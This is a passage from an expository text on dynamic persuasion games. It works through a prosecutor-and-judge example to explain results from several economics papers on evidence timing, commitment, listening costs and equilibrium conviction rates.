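She therefore wants the steepest line upwards and the shallowest line downwards. V curves upwards while the judge is listening and is flat beyond the target. The steepest line leads exactly to the target, since stronger news would take longer to find and wouldn't benefit her any further. The shallowest line leads to 0, because conclusive proof of innocence is the rarest kind of bad news. This result, Proposition 1 of Che and colleagues, reduces her options to looking for an alibi, looking for a breakthrough that takes the judge straight to the target,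 or dividing her effort between them.

| What she looks for | The judge's belief while nothing turns up | Name in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| An alibi | Rises | Confidence building |
| A breakthrough | Falls | Confidence spending |
| Both, with half her effort on each | Stands still | Confidence preserving |

Che and colleagues also illustrate these with a salesperson. She builds confidence by discussing a side effect that most buyers don't need to worry about, because ruling it out makes a sale more likely. She spends confidence by promoting a feature that most buyers have no use for. This may win over a few buyers at once, but the rest lose interest.

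### The same verdicts at different speeds

If the prosecutor looks only for alibis until the belief reaches the target p\*, she wins with probability p/p\*. She wins with the same probability if she divides her effort, because breakthroughs then arrive at rate λp(1 − p) ÷ [2(p\* − p)] and alibis at rate λ(1 − p) ÷ 2, so a breakthrough comes first with probability p/p\*. Both methods leave the judge's belief at 0 or p\* with the same probabilities, and they differ only in how long they take.

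The average length of the alibi search is the judge's expected listening cost, calculated earlier, divided by c. When she divides her effort, the belief stands still and the arrival rates stay constant, so the average time is one divided by their sum:

2(p\* − p) ÷ [λp\*(1 − p)]

| Target | Current belief | Alibis only | Divided effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.521 | 0.3 | 0.70 months | 1.21 months |
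| 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.73 months | 1.05 months |
| 0.95 | 0.6 | 1.89 months | 1.84 months |
| 0.99 | 0.5 | 2.79 months | 1.98 months |

When the judge's belief is already near the target, a short search that finds no alibi is enough to reach it. The same method is slow when the defendant is guilty and the belief is far below a demanding target. Raising the belief from 0.5 to 0.99 takes 4.6 months without an alibi, whereas a breakthrough could come on any day.

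Distance from the target explains only part of this. When the belief is 0.1 and the target is 0.95, looking only for alibis is again quicker, taking 1.41 months rather than 1.99. Nine in ten defendants are innocent at that belief, and the prosecutor finds their alibis twice as fast if she puts all her effort into looking for them.

Two methods can have similar average trial lengths but lead to convictions at very different times. If the belief in guilt must rise from 0.6 to 0.95, every conviction under the alibi search comes after exactly 2.54 months. With divided effort, 42% of convictions come in the first month and 20% take more than three months.

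### Whether the target is above 0.943

Che and colleagues show that if the target is below about 0.943, looking only for alibis is quicker than dividing effort at every belief. The judge's threshold is 0.5, so every equilibrium that comes close to the 60% conviction rate has a target far below 0.943. In those equilibria, the prosecutor with a prior of 0.3 looks only for alibis.

With a target of 0.95, her best method changes with the belief:

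- Below 0.53, she looks for alibis, and the belief rises towards 0.53.
- At 0.53, she divides her effort, and the belief stays there until an alibi or a breakthrough arrives.
- Between 0.53 and 0.78, she looks for breakthroughs, and the belief falls towards 0.53.
- Above 0.78, she looks for alibis until the belief reaches the target.

The cut-offs of 0.53 and 0.78 follow from the paper's formulas and depend only on the target. Neither side's costs affect them, because both sides prefer the quicker method.

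This pattern would matter in a court that convicts only when it is at least 95% sure, since every target would then be at least 0.95. With a prior of 0.3 and a target of 0.95, the mixed method reaches a verdict in 1.79 months on average, compared with 1.82 for alibis alone. With a target of 0.99, it takes 1.84 months, compared with 2.33.

### Which side loses patience first

The prosecutor's behaviour at low beliefs depends on whether she or the judge gains more from a conviction at the target belief p\*, relative to each side's own cost of time. The prosecutor gains 1, and the judge gains 2p\* − 1 compared with acquitting.

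Suppose first that the prosecutor gains more, as in Proposition 2. He always does when the two sides' monthly costs are equal, because 2p\* − 1 is below 1. The judge then loses patience first, so his incentives determine the lowest belief at which he still listens.

With a target of 0.6, for example, the judge listens at beliefs from about 0.114 up to 0.6, and the prosecutor looks for alibis throughout this range. Starting from a belief of 0.3, she wins half her cases in an average of 0.88 months. Near 0.114, she has a particular reason not to look for breakthroughs. If none arrived, the belief would fall below that level and the judge would acquit, even though the prosecutor would still like to continue.

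If the belief is already below 0.114, the judge is about to acquit, and she has time for only one quick attempt:

| Current belief | What she tries |
|---|---|
| 0.027 to 0.114 | News that raises the belief to 0.114, so that he keeps listening |
| 0.021 to 0.027 | News that raises the belief straight to 0.6, so that he convicts |
| Below 0.021 | Nothing |

At a belief of 0.1, news that would raise the belief to 0.114 arrives at a rate of about 6 a month, and news that would raise it to 0.6 arrives at a rate of 0.18 a month. Regaining the judge's attention is worth much less to the sender than a conviction, but at this belief it is so much easier that she prefers it. At lower beliefs, both kinds of news are rare, so she looks for news that would bring a conviction.

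When his belief is below 0.027, the judge does not wait for either attempt. News that moves him to 0.114 has no value to him, because at that belief he is indifferent between listening and acquitting. News that moves him to 0.6 would have some value, but it is too rare to justify the listening cost.

Che and colleagues call this a "Hail Mary" pitch. It cannot succeed in their continuous-time model, because the judge acts immediately. They still require the prosecutor to choose the attempt that would serve her best if she had a brief moment left, as she would in a version of the model with short, separate periods, where the attempt would occasionally work.

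Under Proposition 3, a prosecutor who gains no more than the judge, relative to costs, is the first to want to stop. Near the lowest belief at which she is willing to continue, she looks for breakthroughs and lets the judge's belief fall, since she has little left to lose. She stops when the belief reaches that level, because below it even the best attempt would not cover its cost.

### What giving up early does to the conviction rate

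In the 2021 working-paper version of *Keeping the Listener Engaged*, Che and colleagues' fourth proposition shows that if the prosecutor gains more than the judge, or if the prior p₀ is high enough, the final belief is either 0 or the target p\*. The prosecutor then wins with probability p₀/p\*. This has the same form as the static optimum, with the target in place of the judge's threshold. She changes which evidence she looks for to save time, without changing the verdicts.

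If she gains less and the prior is low, the lower final belief is no longer 0. Write p̲ for the belief at which she gives up. Her chance of winning is then

(p₀ − p̲) ÷ (p\* − p̲)

which is less than p₀/p\*. The judge now acquits some guilty defendants, whereas in the static optimum every acquitted defendant is innocent.

The paper illustrates both cases with a target of 0.95, λ = 1, c = 0.035, and the same payoffs for the judge as in the trial. A conviction is worth 1 to the sender in one case and 0.3 in the other. The judge gains 0.9 at the target, which is less than the sender gains when a conviction is worth 1 to him and more than he gains when it is worth 0.3. A sender who values a conviction at 0.3 is equivalent to a prosecutor who values it at 1 but has a search cost of about 0.117 per month.

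In the second case, she gives up at a belief of about 0.11, and she is willing to let the belief fall that far if the prior is below about 0.25. At a prior of 0.2, her options compare as follows:

| Method | Convictions | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Look for breakthroughs and give up at 0.11 | 10.7% | 0.66 months |
| Continue until the belief reaches 0 or 0.95 | 21.1% | 1.63 months |

Giving up early halves her chance of winning but saves almost a month. After costs, it leaves her with 3.0% of the value of a conviction, compared with 2.0% if she continues to the end. As the prior rises past 0.25, she switches to the longer method, and the conviction rate jumps from about 17% to 26%, while the average time jumps from 0.9 months to 1.7.

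If the prosecutor has to give up early, the judge would prefer her to make this switch at a lower prior. Stopping early saves the prosecutor time but leads the judge to make more mistakes, whereas in ordinary decision problems the person who saves time by stopping early is also the one who becomes less accurate.

This loss does not prevent the 60% conviction rate. As the target falls towards 0.5, the judge's gain of 2p\* − 1 falls towards zero, while the prosecutor's gain stays at 1. With a target of 0.521, a month would have to cost him less than a twentieth of what it costs her for her to lose patience before he did. So for any fixed ratio between their costs, the equilibria closest to the static optimum end at 0 or the target.

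They also keep its uneven accuracy, since acquittals are always correct but convictions are often wrong. Che and colleagues remark that a judge who thought guilt unlikely would choose the opposite kind of evidence if he ran the investigation himself. They rely on Che and Mierendorff's *Optimal Dynamic Allocation of Attention* (2018), in which such a decision-maker looks for conclusive proof of guilt and, if none turns up, eventually acquits with some doubt remaining.

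At a cost of 0.035 a month, however, this is his better choice only if the prior is below about 0.044. With a prior of 0.3, he would do better to start by looking for alibis, as the prosecutor does. Unlike the prosecutor, once the odds of guilt were even, he would split his effort between looking for conclusive proof of guilt and conclusive proof of innocence until he knew the truth.

### When convictions come

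The working paper also predicts that, when the prosecutor gains more than the judge, the average length of a trial first rises and then falls as the prior increases. With a target of 0.95, it is 1.4 months at a prior of 0.1, peaks at about 1.9 months at a prior just below 0.5, and falls to 0.7 months at 0.9. Che and colleagues conclude that decisions take longer when the prior is more uncertain. This fits a high target better than a low one, since with a target of 0.6 the formula for the average time peaks at a prior of only about 0.09.

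The timing of convictions differs more than the averages do. Che and colleagues plot it for four priors, with a conviction worth 0.3 to the sender and the other values as above. The priors below are one example from each range they distinguish.

| Prior | What the prosecutor does | When convictions come |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Looks for alibis | All after exactly 23 days |
| 0.7 | Looks for breakthroughs, then divides her effort | From the first day, but at half the rate after 22 days |
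| 0.3 | Looks for alibis, then divides her effort | None for 30 days, then at a steady rate |
| 0.18 | Looks for breakthroughs, then gives up | All within 17 days, in only 8% of cases |

A quick conviction can therefore come from a weak case as well as a strong one. At a prior of 0.18, the prosecutor soon stops trying, so any conviction she wins comes quickly. At 0.9, she wins quickly because the judge needs little more persuading. An observer who saw only the dates of convictions could tell the two cases apart because the dates vary in the weak case and are all the same in the strong one.

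## The assumptions that let a sender persuade without promising future evidence

In the model of Che and colleagues, a prosecutor who cannot promise future evidence can still come close to the 60% conviction rate, because if she pauses early, the judge waits for her to resume. Whether he can reasonably expect her to resume depends on details of the model that look minor.

### A fixed cost for every hearing

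In this model, the judge's payoff falls in proportion to the evidence he hears, so a short final piece barely lowers it. Suppose instead that evidence comes in separate hearings, that each lowers his payoff by 0.01 however much the prosecutor presents, and that both sides expect a target of 0.6.

When the judge's belief p is just below 0.6, one more hearing is enough. The prosecutor searches for an alibi just long enough to bring the belief to 0.6 if none turns up, since she gains nothing from searching longer. By Bayes plausibility, she finds an alibi with probability 1 − p/0.6. An alibi saves the judge from convicting an innocent defendant, which is worth 1 to him, so this probability is also his gain from the hearing. The gain is 0.01 at a belief of 0.594, and above that belief he would rather convict at once.

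The target therefore cannot be 0.6. The prosecutor knows that the judge will convict from 0.594, so she stops there. But the same argument then applies to 0.594:

| Step | Target both sides expect | Belief from which the judge convicts at once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.594 |
| 2 | 0.594 | 0.588 |
| 3 | 0.588 | 0.582 |
| … | … | … |
| 18 | 0.5058 | 0.5007 |

Another hearing is most useful to a judge at 0.5, but with a target of 0.5007 even he would gain only 0.0014 from it, so the judge never listens. Any other starting target unravels in the same way. A lower cost only adds steps, with 182 of them at 0.001 per hearing. Che and colleagues conclude that persuasion then collapses, because the only Markov perfect equilibrium is one in which the judge rules without hearing anything.

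A cost proportional to the length of the search prevents this. Near a belief of 0.6, an alibi search finds an alibi at a rate of 0.4 a month and costs the judge 0.035 a month, so his gain is more than eleven times his cost, however short the search. Reading a few more pages of a file has a roughly proportional cost. The cost of a court day or a sales appointment is closer to fixed, because the receiver gives up the time whether he learns much or little.

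Persuasion would also fail if the trial had a known final hearing, even with proportional costs. The prosecutor has nothing to offer after that hearing, so she aims for a belief of exactly 0.5 and the judge gains nothing by attending. He therefore rules before it, which makes the previous hearing the last one, and the same reasoning applies to each hearing back to the first. The model of Che and colleagues avoids this because its trial has no final date.

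### A sender who must continue or withdraw

In the model of Che and colleagues, the prosecutor can *pass*, meaning that she can produce no evidence for the moment without ending the trial. Henry and Ottaviani (2019), in *Research and the Approval Process*, study a sender who cannot. A drug company pays for trials that produce a noisy public stream of evidence, and a regulator decides whether to approve the drug. The regulator pays nothing for the trials, but both sides discount the future. The paper compares three sets of rules, which roughly follow the history of drug approval in the United States:

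- *Informer authority.* The company can apply only once, and the regulator must then approve or reject. After 1905, a council of the American Medical Association could decline to endorse a drug but could not ask for more research.
- *No commitment.* The regulator can turn down an application and wait for more evidence. The company must then continue its research or withdraw. A 1938 law, passed after a toxic medicine killed some 106 people, moved the system in this direction.
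- *Evaluator commitment.* The regulator fixes its approval standard before the research begins, as the Food and Drug Administration could after the reforms of 1962.

Under informer authority, the company applies as soon as the regulator is just willing to approve. The regulator approves because a refusal would bring no further evidence. As research costs and discounting go to zero, the company's payoff approaches the static optimum, even though the company never commits to an experiment.

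If neither side can commit, the regulator can do better by refusing an application. Suppose the belief in the drug has reached 0.5 and the company applies. If the regulator refuses, the company can withdraw and get nothing, or continue testing with a good chance of approval. It continues, so the regulator gets more evidence. The regulator approves only when further evidence is no longer worth the delay.

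The company decides how far the belief may fall before the company withdraws. A stricter approval standard makes it withdraw sooner, but earlier withdrawal gives the regulator less reason to be strict. Because these responses run in opposite directions, only one pair of approval and withdrawal standards is consistent with both, so the equilibrium outcome is unique.

If trials are free to the company, it never withdraws, and the regulator's best standard has a simple form. Suppose that the regulator gains 1 from approving a good drug and loses 1 from approving a bad one. Its standard is then

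S = ξ ÷ (2ξ − 1), where ξ = ½ + √(¼ + 2r ÷ κ²)

As before, r is the discount rate and κ measures how informative the stream is. With a prior of 0.3, the results are:

| Discount rate r | Standard without commitment | Drugs eventually approved | Approved under informer authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| κ² | 0.67 | 45% | 60% |
| 0.1κ² | 0.87 | 34% | 60% |
| 0.01κ² | 0.98 | 31% | 60% |

As discounting vanishes, one set of rules leads to the static optimum and the other to full disclosure.

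Che and colleagues argue that many outcomes would again be possible if the company could pause without withdrawing. Suppose both sides expect the company to present nothing more once the belief reaches 0.55. The regulator then approves at 0.55, because refusing would only cause delay. If both sides instead expect a target of 0.9, the company gains nothing by pausing at 0.55, because the regulator waits for the research to resume. As costs approach zero, any target above 0.5 becomes possible, as it does in Che and colleagues' own model.

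If research is costly, a regulator that can commit chooses a more lenient standard than one that cannot. Leniency encourages the company to persist after disappointing results, and Henry and Ottaviani show that both sides gain. The regulator has to be bound to this standard because it would prefer a stricter one once the results looked promising. If research is expensive enough, informer authority is better still for the two sides' combined welfare, because the regulator ignores the company's research costs when it asks for more evidence, and the company responds by abandoning too many good drugs.

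### A receiver who cannot interrupt, or can investigate

*A Theory of Influence* (Brocas and Carrillo, 2005), later published as *Influence through ignorance* (2007), removes the receiver's right to interrupt. In its main example, a committee's chair decides when to end the debate, and the committee cannot vote until then. Everyone hears the same evidence, which costs nothing to produce.

A judge in the committee's position would need no rent, because he could not leave. The prosecutor would stop when the judge's belief in guilt reached 0.5, or when it came so close to 0 that the case was hopeless. She could bring the probability of conviction as close to 60% as she liked, without commitment or relying on the judge's expectations about her.

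Brocas and Carrillo then let the receiver pay to learn the truth. Suppose this costs the judge 0.1. Investigating gives him 0.9 after costs, so he convicts without investigating only if his belief is at least 0.9. The prosecutor has to raise her target to 0.9, and she wins 33.3% of cases. In equilibrium the judge never investigates, since he is either certain of innocence or confident enough of guilt to convict. But his option to investigate still removes most of the prosecutor's advantage over full disclosure. If investigating costs him 0.5 or more, the option makes no difference.

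The concave envelope gives the same answer. At beliefs between 0.1 and 0.9, the judge investigates and convicts only the guilty, so the prosecutor's indirect payoff equals the belief. The envelope runs in a straight line from (0, 0) to (0.9, 1), and its height at the prior of 0.3 is one third. The prosecutor still reaches the static optimum, but her payoff at that optimum is lower because the judge can investigate.

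### News the sender does not control

Information from other sources usually hurts the sender too, but Bizzotto and Vigier (2020), in *Can a Better Informed Listener be Easier to Persuade?*, find that more accurate news sometimes helps her. In their model, the receiver has the judge's payoffs and three periods in which to decide. The sender can release any amount of evidence in each period, as in the model of Koh and colleagues, but she cannot commit to what she will release in later periods. Public news that may be wrong arrives between periods.

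Suppose both sides value a payoff 11% less for each period of delay. With a prior of 0.3, the formulas in the paper's appendix give these results:

| Chance that the news is right | Belief at which the judge convicts in period 1 | Convictions |
|---|---|---|
| 56% or less | 0.5 | 60% |
| 60% | 0.559 | 53.6% |
| 70% | 0.696 | 43.1% |
| 71% | 0.661 | 45.4% |
| 75% | 0.708 | 42.4% |

If the news is poor, the judge does not think it worth waiting for, and the prosecutor gets the full static optimum. Better news gives him a reason to wait, so she has to offer more to get a conviction now. The exception is between 70% and 71%, where her conviction rate rises.

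The reason is the choice she would face in period 2. In the last period, a belief of 0.5 is enough for a conviction, but in period 2 she needs about 0.62 because the judge could still wait for one more piece of news. She can either settle the case in period 2, clearing some defendants and raising the belief to 0.62 for the rest, or keep the judge undecided and try again in period 3. Only settling the case gives him useful evidence.

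If the news is 70% accurate, the sender would settle in period 2. The judge foresees this in period 1 and has an extra reason to wait, so she must raise his belief further to get him to convict immediately. At 71%, the belief she needs in period 2 is just high enough that she would rather keep him undecided. He then has no extra reason to wait, so he convicts in period 1 at a lower belief.

This prosecutor would benefit from promising to say less later, whereas in the model of Che and colleagues she needs the judge to believe that she will say more. A general power to commit would help in both cases. An obligation to produce evidence can also help in both, though less directly here. If this prosecutor binds herself to release a little evidence in period 3, she needs a slightly higher belief to win in period 2. That can lead her to keep the judge undecided in period 2, in which case he convicts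 in period 1 at a lower belief. Bizzotto and Vigier make this point, and also note that their main result needs more than two periods and fails if a single piece of news can settle the matter.

*Dynamic Persuasion with Outside Information* (Bizzotto, Rüdiger and Vigier, 2020) studies this kind of conclusive news with a deadline. In its example, a law firm must promote or dismiss a lawyer within a fixed number of years, and she can take cases that test her ability or cases that reveal little. If outside news can prove only that she is a bad lawyer, she may keep the firm uncertain until the deadline, when the firm has no more news to wait for and will accept weaker evidence.

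She delays only if both sides are patient, the news is moderately accurate and the deadline is near. More accurate news can therefore leave the firm worse off, if it leads her to delay. A later deadline can bring the decision forward, because delaying is no longer worthwhile for her. Without outside news, or without a deadline, the firm decides in the first period.

### Discounting instead of listening costs

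Che and colleagues' model deducts an amount from both sides' payoffs for each month of evidence. If both sides instead discount future payoffs, the same range of outcomes remains possible, from no persuasion to the prosecutor winning nearly 60% of cases. A judge who discounts at 3.5% a month would sit through an alibi search with a target belief in guilt of about 0.513, and the prosecutor would win 58.5% of cases.

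Because producing evidence now costs the prosecutor nothing, she never gives up voluntarily. If the judge is willing to start listening, his final belief that the defendant is guilty is always either 0 or the target. Guilty defendants no longer go free because a discouraged prosecutor stopped early. Discounting can still cause unravelling if each hearing takes a fixed amount of time, however much evidence it contains.

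### A judge who remembers broken promises

Markov perfect equilibrium rules out punishing the prosecutor for a broken promise. If the judge could punish her and the prior were below 0.5, he could threaten to stop listening and acquit, which would leave her with nothing.

Che and colleagues argue that this threat makes every conviction rate between 0 and 60% possible as costs vanish. In Markov equilibria, by contrast, the prosecutor gets either no convictions or a rate of at least close to 30%, since she can always reveal the truth to a judge who is listening. The threat could, for example, make her search for conclusive proof of guilt and stop when the judge's belief in guilt falls to 0.2, which wins only 12.5% of cases.

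If the prior is above 0.5, a judge who stops listening convicts, which is what the prosecutor wants. Che and colleagues know of no clear punishment for this case and conjecture that memory adds nothing. If they are right, then with a prior of 0.7 and vanishing costs, the prosecutor would win between 70% and 100% of cases whether or not the judge remembered the past.

The same difficulty arises near the end of any persuasive trial. The prosecutor is most tempted to stop just after the belief passes 0.5. She continues because the judge would wait if she stopped. A threat to stop listening would not keep her going, because ending the trial at that point would reward her.

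### Experiments the judge cannot see

So far the judge has always known what the prosecutor was looking for. Che and colleagues suggest extending the model to a receiver who sees only the results, but they do not analyse that case.

The search for an alibi raises the judge's belief that the defendant is guilty only if he knows that the prosecutor is looking. If he could not observe her search, she could stop, save the cost and be sure that no alibi turned up. He would anticipate this and learn nothing from her silence.

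The prosecutor would still search for conclusive proof of guilt, because she wants to find it, but she would win at most 30% of cases this way. She could not win more by adding weaker evidence, because she would secretly lower her standards and report more false alarms.

In Henry and Ottaviani's model, the outcomes do not change if the company sees its results in private and can prove them, as long as the regulator knows how long the research lasted. Without that knowledge, the regulator cannot tell whether a lack of bad results means that the drug is safe or that the company stopped testing.

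### Which equilibrium to expect

When many equilibria exist, the model does not by itself predict a conviction rate near 60%. With a prior of 0.3 and a listening cost of 0.035 a month, the possibilities include:

| Target | Convictions | Judge's gain over acquitting at once, after listening costs |
|---|---|---|
| None (collapse) | 0% | 0 |
| 0.521 | 57.5% | About 0 |
| 0.6 | 50% | 0.07 |
| 0.8 | 37.5% | 0.18 |
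| 0.95 | 31.6% | 0.22 |

Both sides prefer a target of 0.6 to the collapse, so they have good reason to avoid the collapse if they can talk beforehand. They disagree about the other targets. Her convictions trade off one for one against his rent, so once costs vanish, no target is more efficient than the others or better for both sides.

One argument for expecting the sender's best equilibrium is that she controls the evidence and can announce when she will stop. If the judge believes that she will stop at 0.521, she has no reason to do anything else. But the judge could also announce that he will not convict below 0.95, and if she believes him, that target is an equilibrium too. The side with an established practice seems more likely to prevail. This may favour a regulator with a published standard over a company bringing its first drug, and an experienced salesperson over a first-time buyer.

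The sender can keep a doubtful judge listening by raising her target slightly, at little loss to her. He gains almost nothing at her best target, so even a slight doubt about her could make him leave. If he thinks there is a 10% chance that she will stop at 0.5 and that he will then convict, a target of about 0.524 is enough to keep him listening, and she wins 57.3% of cases if she carries it out. Even if he thinks the chance is 50%, a target of 0.545 is enough, and she wins 55%.

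The judge's reaction to pauses is a more serious problem. For persuasion to work, he must be as confident that the prosecutor will resume after her tenth unexplained pause as after her first. If he came to see a pause as a sign that she had finished, he would convict at any belief above 0.5, and she would pause as soon as his belief passed that point. He would foresee this and not listen in the first place. The prosecutor therefore comes close to 60% only if the judge learns from her evidence without inferring anything from her pauses.

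## When the sender can release any amount of evidence at any moment

Suppose the prosecutor can now run any experiment whenever she likes and get the result at once, without waiting for laboratories or witnesses. Each month that passes still makes the judge worse off, and he can still rule on any day. As before, a prosecutor who cares only about the verdict runs the 3/7 test on the first day. Evidence now comes late only if she chooses to delay it, perhaps because she bills by the month or because a long trial brings publicity.

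Koh and colleagues solve this problem for general sender and receiver payoffs. A prosecutor who values delay can get more than the static optimum of 0.6 if she can commit to a schedule of future releases. The most she can get this way is her *best committed payoff*.

### Choosing how the trial ends

A schedule of releases can be very complicated, because each day's evidence may depend on everything the judge has already heard. Koh and colleagues show that the sender only has to choose how likely the trial is to end with each combination of final belief and date. She can then tell the judge nothing until the day he should rule, and on that day give him the evidence that moves him to his final belief.

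The final beliefs must average to the prior, as always. In addition, at every date t, continuing must be worth at least as much to a waiting judge as ruling at once:

E[U(μ_τ, τ) | τ > t] ≥ U(E[μ_τ | τ > t], t)

Here τ is the date of the ruling, μ_τ is the belief at that date, and U(μ, t) is the judge's payoff from ruling at date t with belief μ, net of his waiting costs. If the judge knows only that the trial is still going, his belief is the average of the final beliefs still to come, so the right-hand side uses that average.

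Every plan that keeps the judge waiting meets this condition, because he could always ignore the details of what he has heard and rule based only on the fact that the trial continues. The condition is also sufficient, because if the sender stays silent, the judge has no details that would help him rule early. With a finite list of beliefs and dates, the sender's problem becomes a linear program. The number of unknowns grows in proportion to the number of dates, while the number of possible histories grows exponentially.

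### A trial with two dates

Suppose the judge can rule today or next month, and waiting lowers his payoff by 0.1. The prosecutor gets 1 from a conviction today, 1.25 from a conviction next month, and nothing from an acquittal.

If she keeps the judge waiting in all hundred cases, she must give him a rent of 0.1. She then wins fifty convictions next month, worth 62.5 in total. She does better to clear some innocent defendants today:

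| | Guilty | Innocent |
|---|---|---|
| Judge acquits today | 0 | 40 |
| Judge acquits next month | 0 | 6 |
| Judge convicts next month | 30 | 24 |

The 54 convictions are worth 67.5 to the prosecutor, so her payoff per case is 0.675. The judge waits in sixty cases, which lowers his payoff by 6 in total, and next month's evidence saves him from six wrongful convictions, so he is just willing to wait. The forty early acquittals spare him waiting that would not benefit the prosecutor. They also leave the other sixty cases at even odds, where further evidence is most useful to him.

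To check that no plan does better, we can add a term to the prosecutor's payoff that reflects the judge's willingness to wait. For each case that ends next month, we add 1.25 times the judge's gain from having waited, net of the 0.1 he loses by waiting. The weight is 1.25 because each additional correct verdict she gives him means one fewer conviction for her next month. His gain depends on what he would have done today. At even odds he is indifferent between the verdicts, so we can choose any probability that he would have acquitted, and the calculation works with 90%.

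| Belief in guilt | Payoff if he rules today | Payoff if he rules next month, including the priced gain | Height of the line 2.25μ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0 | −0.075 | 0.675 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.125 | 1.125 |
| 0.556 | 1 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 2.25 | 2.25 |

At a belief of 0.5, for example, the judge is right half the time whether he rules today or next month, so waiting only lowers his payoff by 0.1. The entry is therefore 1.25 − 1.25 × 0.1.

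The line 2.25μ is the concave envelope of both payoff columns taken together, and its height at the prior is 0.675. A judge who is willing to wait has an expected gain of at least zero, so adding the weighted gain never understates the sender's payoff from a workable plan. No such plan can therefore give the sender more than 0.675. The sender's plan reaches this limit because all its endings, a belief of 0 at either date and a belief of 0.556 next month, are on the line.

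Koh and colleagues show that optimal plans have this form under mild conditions. With more dates, each date has its own price, and the price attached to an ending is the sum of the prices for all earlier dates. For instance, evidence promised for June gives the judge a reason to wait in both April and May.

### How much delay she wants

In the continuous-time version of the trial, suppose that waiting lowers the judge's payoff by 0.035 a month, and that each month adds a fixed amount b to the value of a conviction but nothing to the value of an acquittal. If b is above 0.035, the prosecutor again begins by clearing forty of the seventy innocent defendants. She then releases alibis at a rate that exactly offsets the judge's loss from waiting, clearing 3.5% of the remaining cases each month. In the cases that remain, the judge's belief in guilt rises from 0.5, and he convicts after 1/0.035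 − 1/b months.

| Value of a month's delay, b | Months before conviction | Final belief | Convictions | Her payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.035 or less | 0 | 0.5 | 60% | 0.60 |
| 0.04 | 3.6 | 0.57 | 53% | 0.605 |
| 0.05 | 8.6 | 0.67 | 44% | 0.635 |
| 0.07 | 14.3 | 0.82 | 36% | 0.73 |
| 0.1 | 18.6 | 0.96 | 31% | 0.89 |

Her payoff is higher than in the static optimum, but her conviction rate is lower because she gives up some convictions in exchange for delay. If a month of delay benefits her less than it hurts the judge, she runs the static test immediately.

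Her plan changes if she values delay equally whatever the verdict. *Attention Capture* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2022) shows that such a sender either persuades in a single step at a fixed date or focuses entirely on holding the receiver's attention. In the trial, her conviction rate is at most 60% minus the judge's expected waiting cost, so each month of waiting lowers this maximum by 0.035 and gives her a benefit of b. If b is below 0.035, she runs the 3/7 test immediately. If b is higher, she keeps the judge waiting as long as she can, 8.6 months on average, and in return he learns the whole truth.

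A prosecutor may also value delay more when the case ends in an acquittal. Koh and colleagues describe a lawyer who earns a fixed sum if she wins or if the trial lasts long enough, but nothing extra for both. She may do best to look for proof of guilt, so that convictions come early and acquittals late.

Finally, the sender may be less patient than the receiver. Promising later evidence can make the receiver wait but cannot make him act sooner, so the sender releases any evidence she will release at the first date. Her best payoff with commitment is therefore the static optimum.

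### Making a promise to reveal the truth credible

Koh and Sanguanmoo illustrate the commitment problem with a receiver who has the judge's payoffs, a prior of 1/3 and a waiting cost of 1/9 per date. The sender wants him to listen for as long as possible and does not care about his verdict. She prefers a certain duration to an uncertain one with the same average.

Without evidence he would acquit and be wrong a third of the time. Learning the truth is therefore worth 1/3 to him, so he is willing to wait up to three dates for it. Her best plan is to keep him waiting for exactly three dates, most simply by saying nothing until date 3 and then revealing the state.

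The receiver has no reason to believe that the sender will keep to this plan. At date 2 he has already waited two dates, but his belief is still 1/3 and the truth is still worth 1/3 to him. He would therefore wait another three dates for it, and she would rather reveal it at date 5.

Koh and Sanguanmoo solve the problem by having her release some information along the way:

| Date | His possible beliefs | Chance that an immediate verdict is wrong | Cost of waiting until date 3 |
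|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 3/9 |
| 1 | 2/9 or 7/9 | 2/9 | 2/9 |
| 2 | 1/9 or 8/9 | 1/9 | 1/9 |
| 3 | 0 or 1 | 0 | 0 |

At date 1, his belief rises to 7/9 in a fifth of cases and falls to 2/9 in the rest. These messages do not affect when he stops, but they steadily improve the accuracy of the verdict he could give immediately. By date 2, learning the truth is worth only 1/9 to him, so he will wait just one more date for it. She cannot delay revealing it any longer, because she cannot take back what she has already told him.

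The general argument is by contradiction. Suppose the sender's plan is optimal, but at some point she could switch to a new continuation that she prefers and the receiver would accept. The receiver was indifferent between staying and leaving under the old plan, so the new continuation leaves him at least as well off, and his earlier reasons for waiting still hold. The sender could therefore have included the new continuation in her plan from the start and done better, so the original plan was not optimal.

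Koh and colleagues extend this result to a sender who also cares about the receiver's action. If there are finitely many dates, she always has a plan that gives her the best payoff she could get by committing and that she never wants to revise. In continuous time, they show that she can make the gain from revising as small as she likes, but they leave open whether she can always eliminate it.

Some plans need no additional messages, because the receiver is already indifferent throughout. These include the two-date trial, its continuous version, and the best plan for a sender who likes uncertain durations. In that last plan, with the same prior of 1/3 and cost of 1/9, the sender reveals the truth at date 1 with probability 5/9. If she does not, she leaves the judge at even odds and then reveals it with probability 2/9 at each later date. He again waits three dates on average, and at even odds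 the value of the truth to him always equals his expected cost of waiting for it.

### The promise she still has to make

These results still require some commitment. In the game Koh and Sanguanmoo have in mind, the sender chooses the experiment behind her next message, and the receiver sees this choice before he decides whether to wait for the result. The sender therefore commits only to her next experiment.

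That single step matters in the two-date trial. Today the prosecutor announces a test for next month that will clear six of the sixty remaining defendants, and the judge waits for the results. If she could instead choose the test after he had waited, she would clear nobody, because he already convicts at even odds. He would foresee this and convict all sixty today. She would then get the static optimum of 0.6 rather than 0.675, her best payoff with commitment.

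The same step explains why a known final date, which ruins persuasion when evidence is slow, does no harm here. The prosecutor has to announce her last test before the judge decides whether to wait for it, so she can offer him just enough to make waiting worthwhile.

A judge's expectations cannot replace this promise when the sender benefits from delay. In the model of Che and colleagues, the prosecutor keeps working because the judge would wait through any pause. A sender who benefits from waiting would pause and never resume, because the judge would keep waiting.

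### A receiver who can absorb only so much

Hébert and Zhong (2026) find in *Engagement Maximization* that commitment is also unnecessary when the receiver can process only a limited amount of information per unit of time. Their main example is an online platform that earns money from users' attention. The platform may design its recommendation algorithm to offer reliable and varied content, but later training on users' behaviour can lead the algorithm to steer users into narrow "rabbit holes" that hold their attention in the short run. Users who expect this may not trust the original design.

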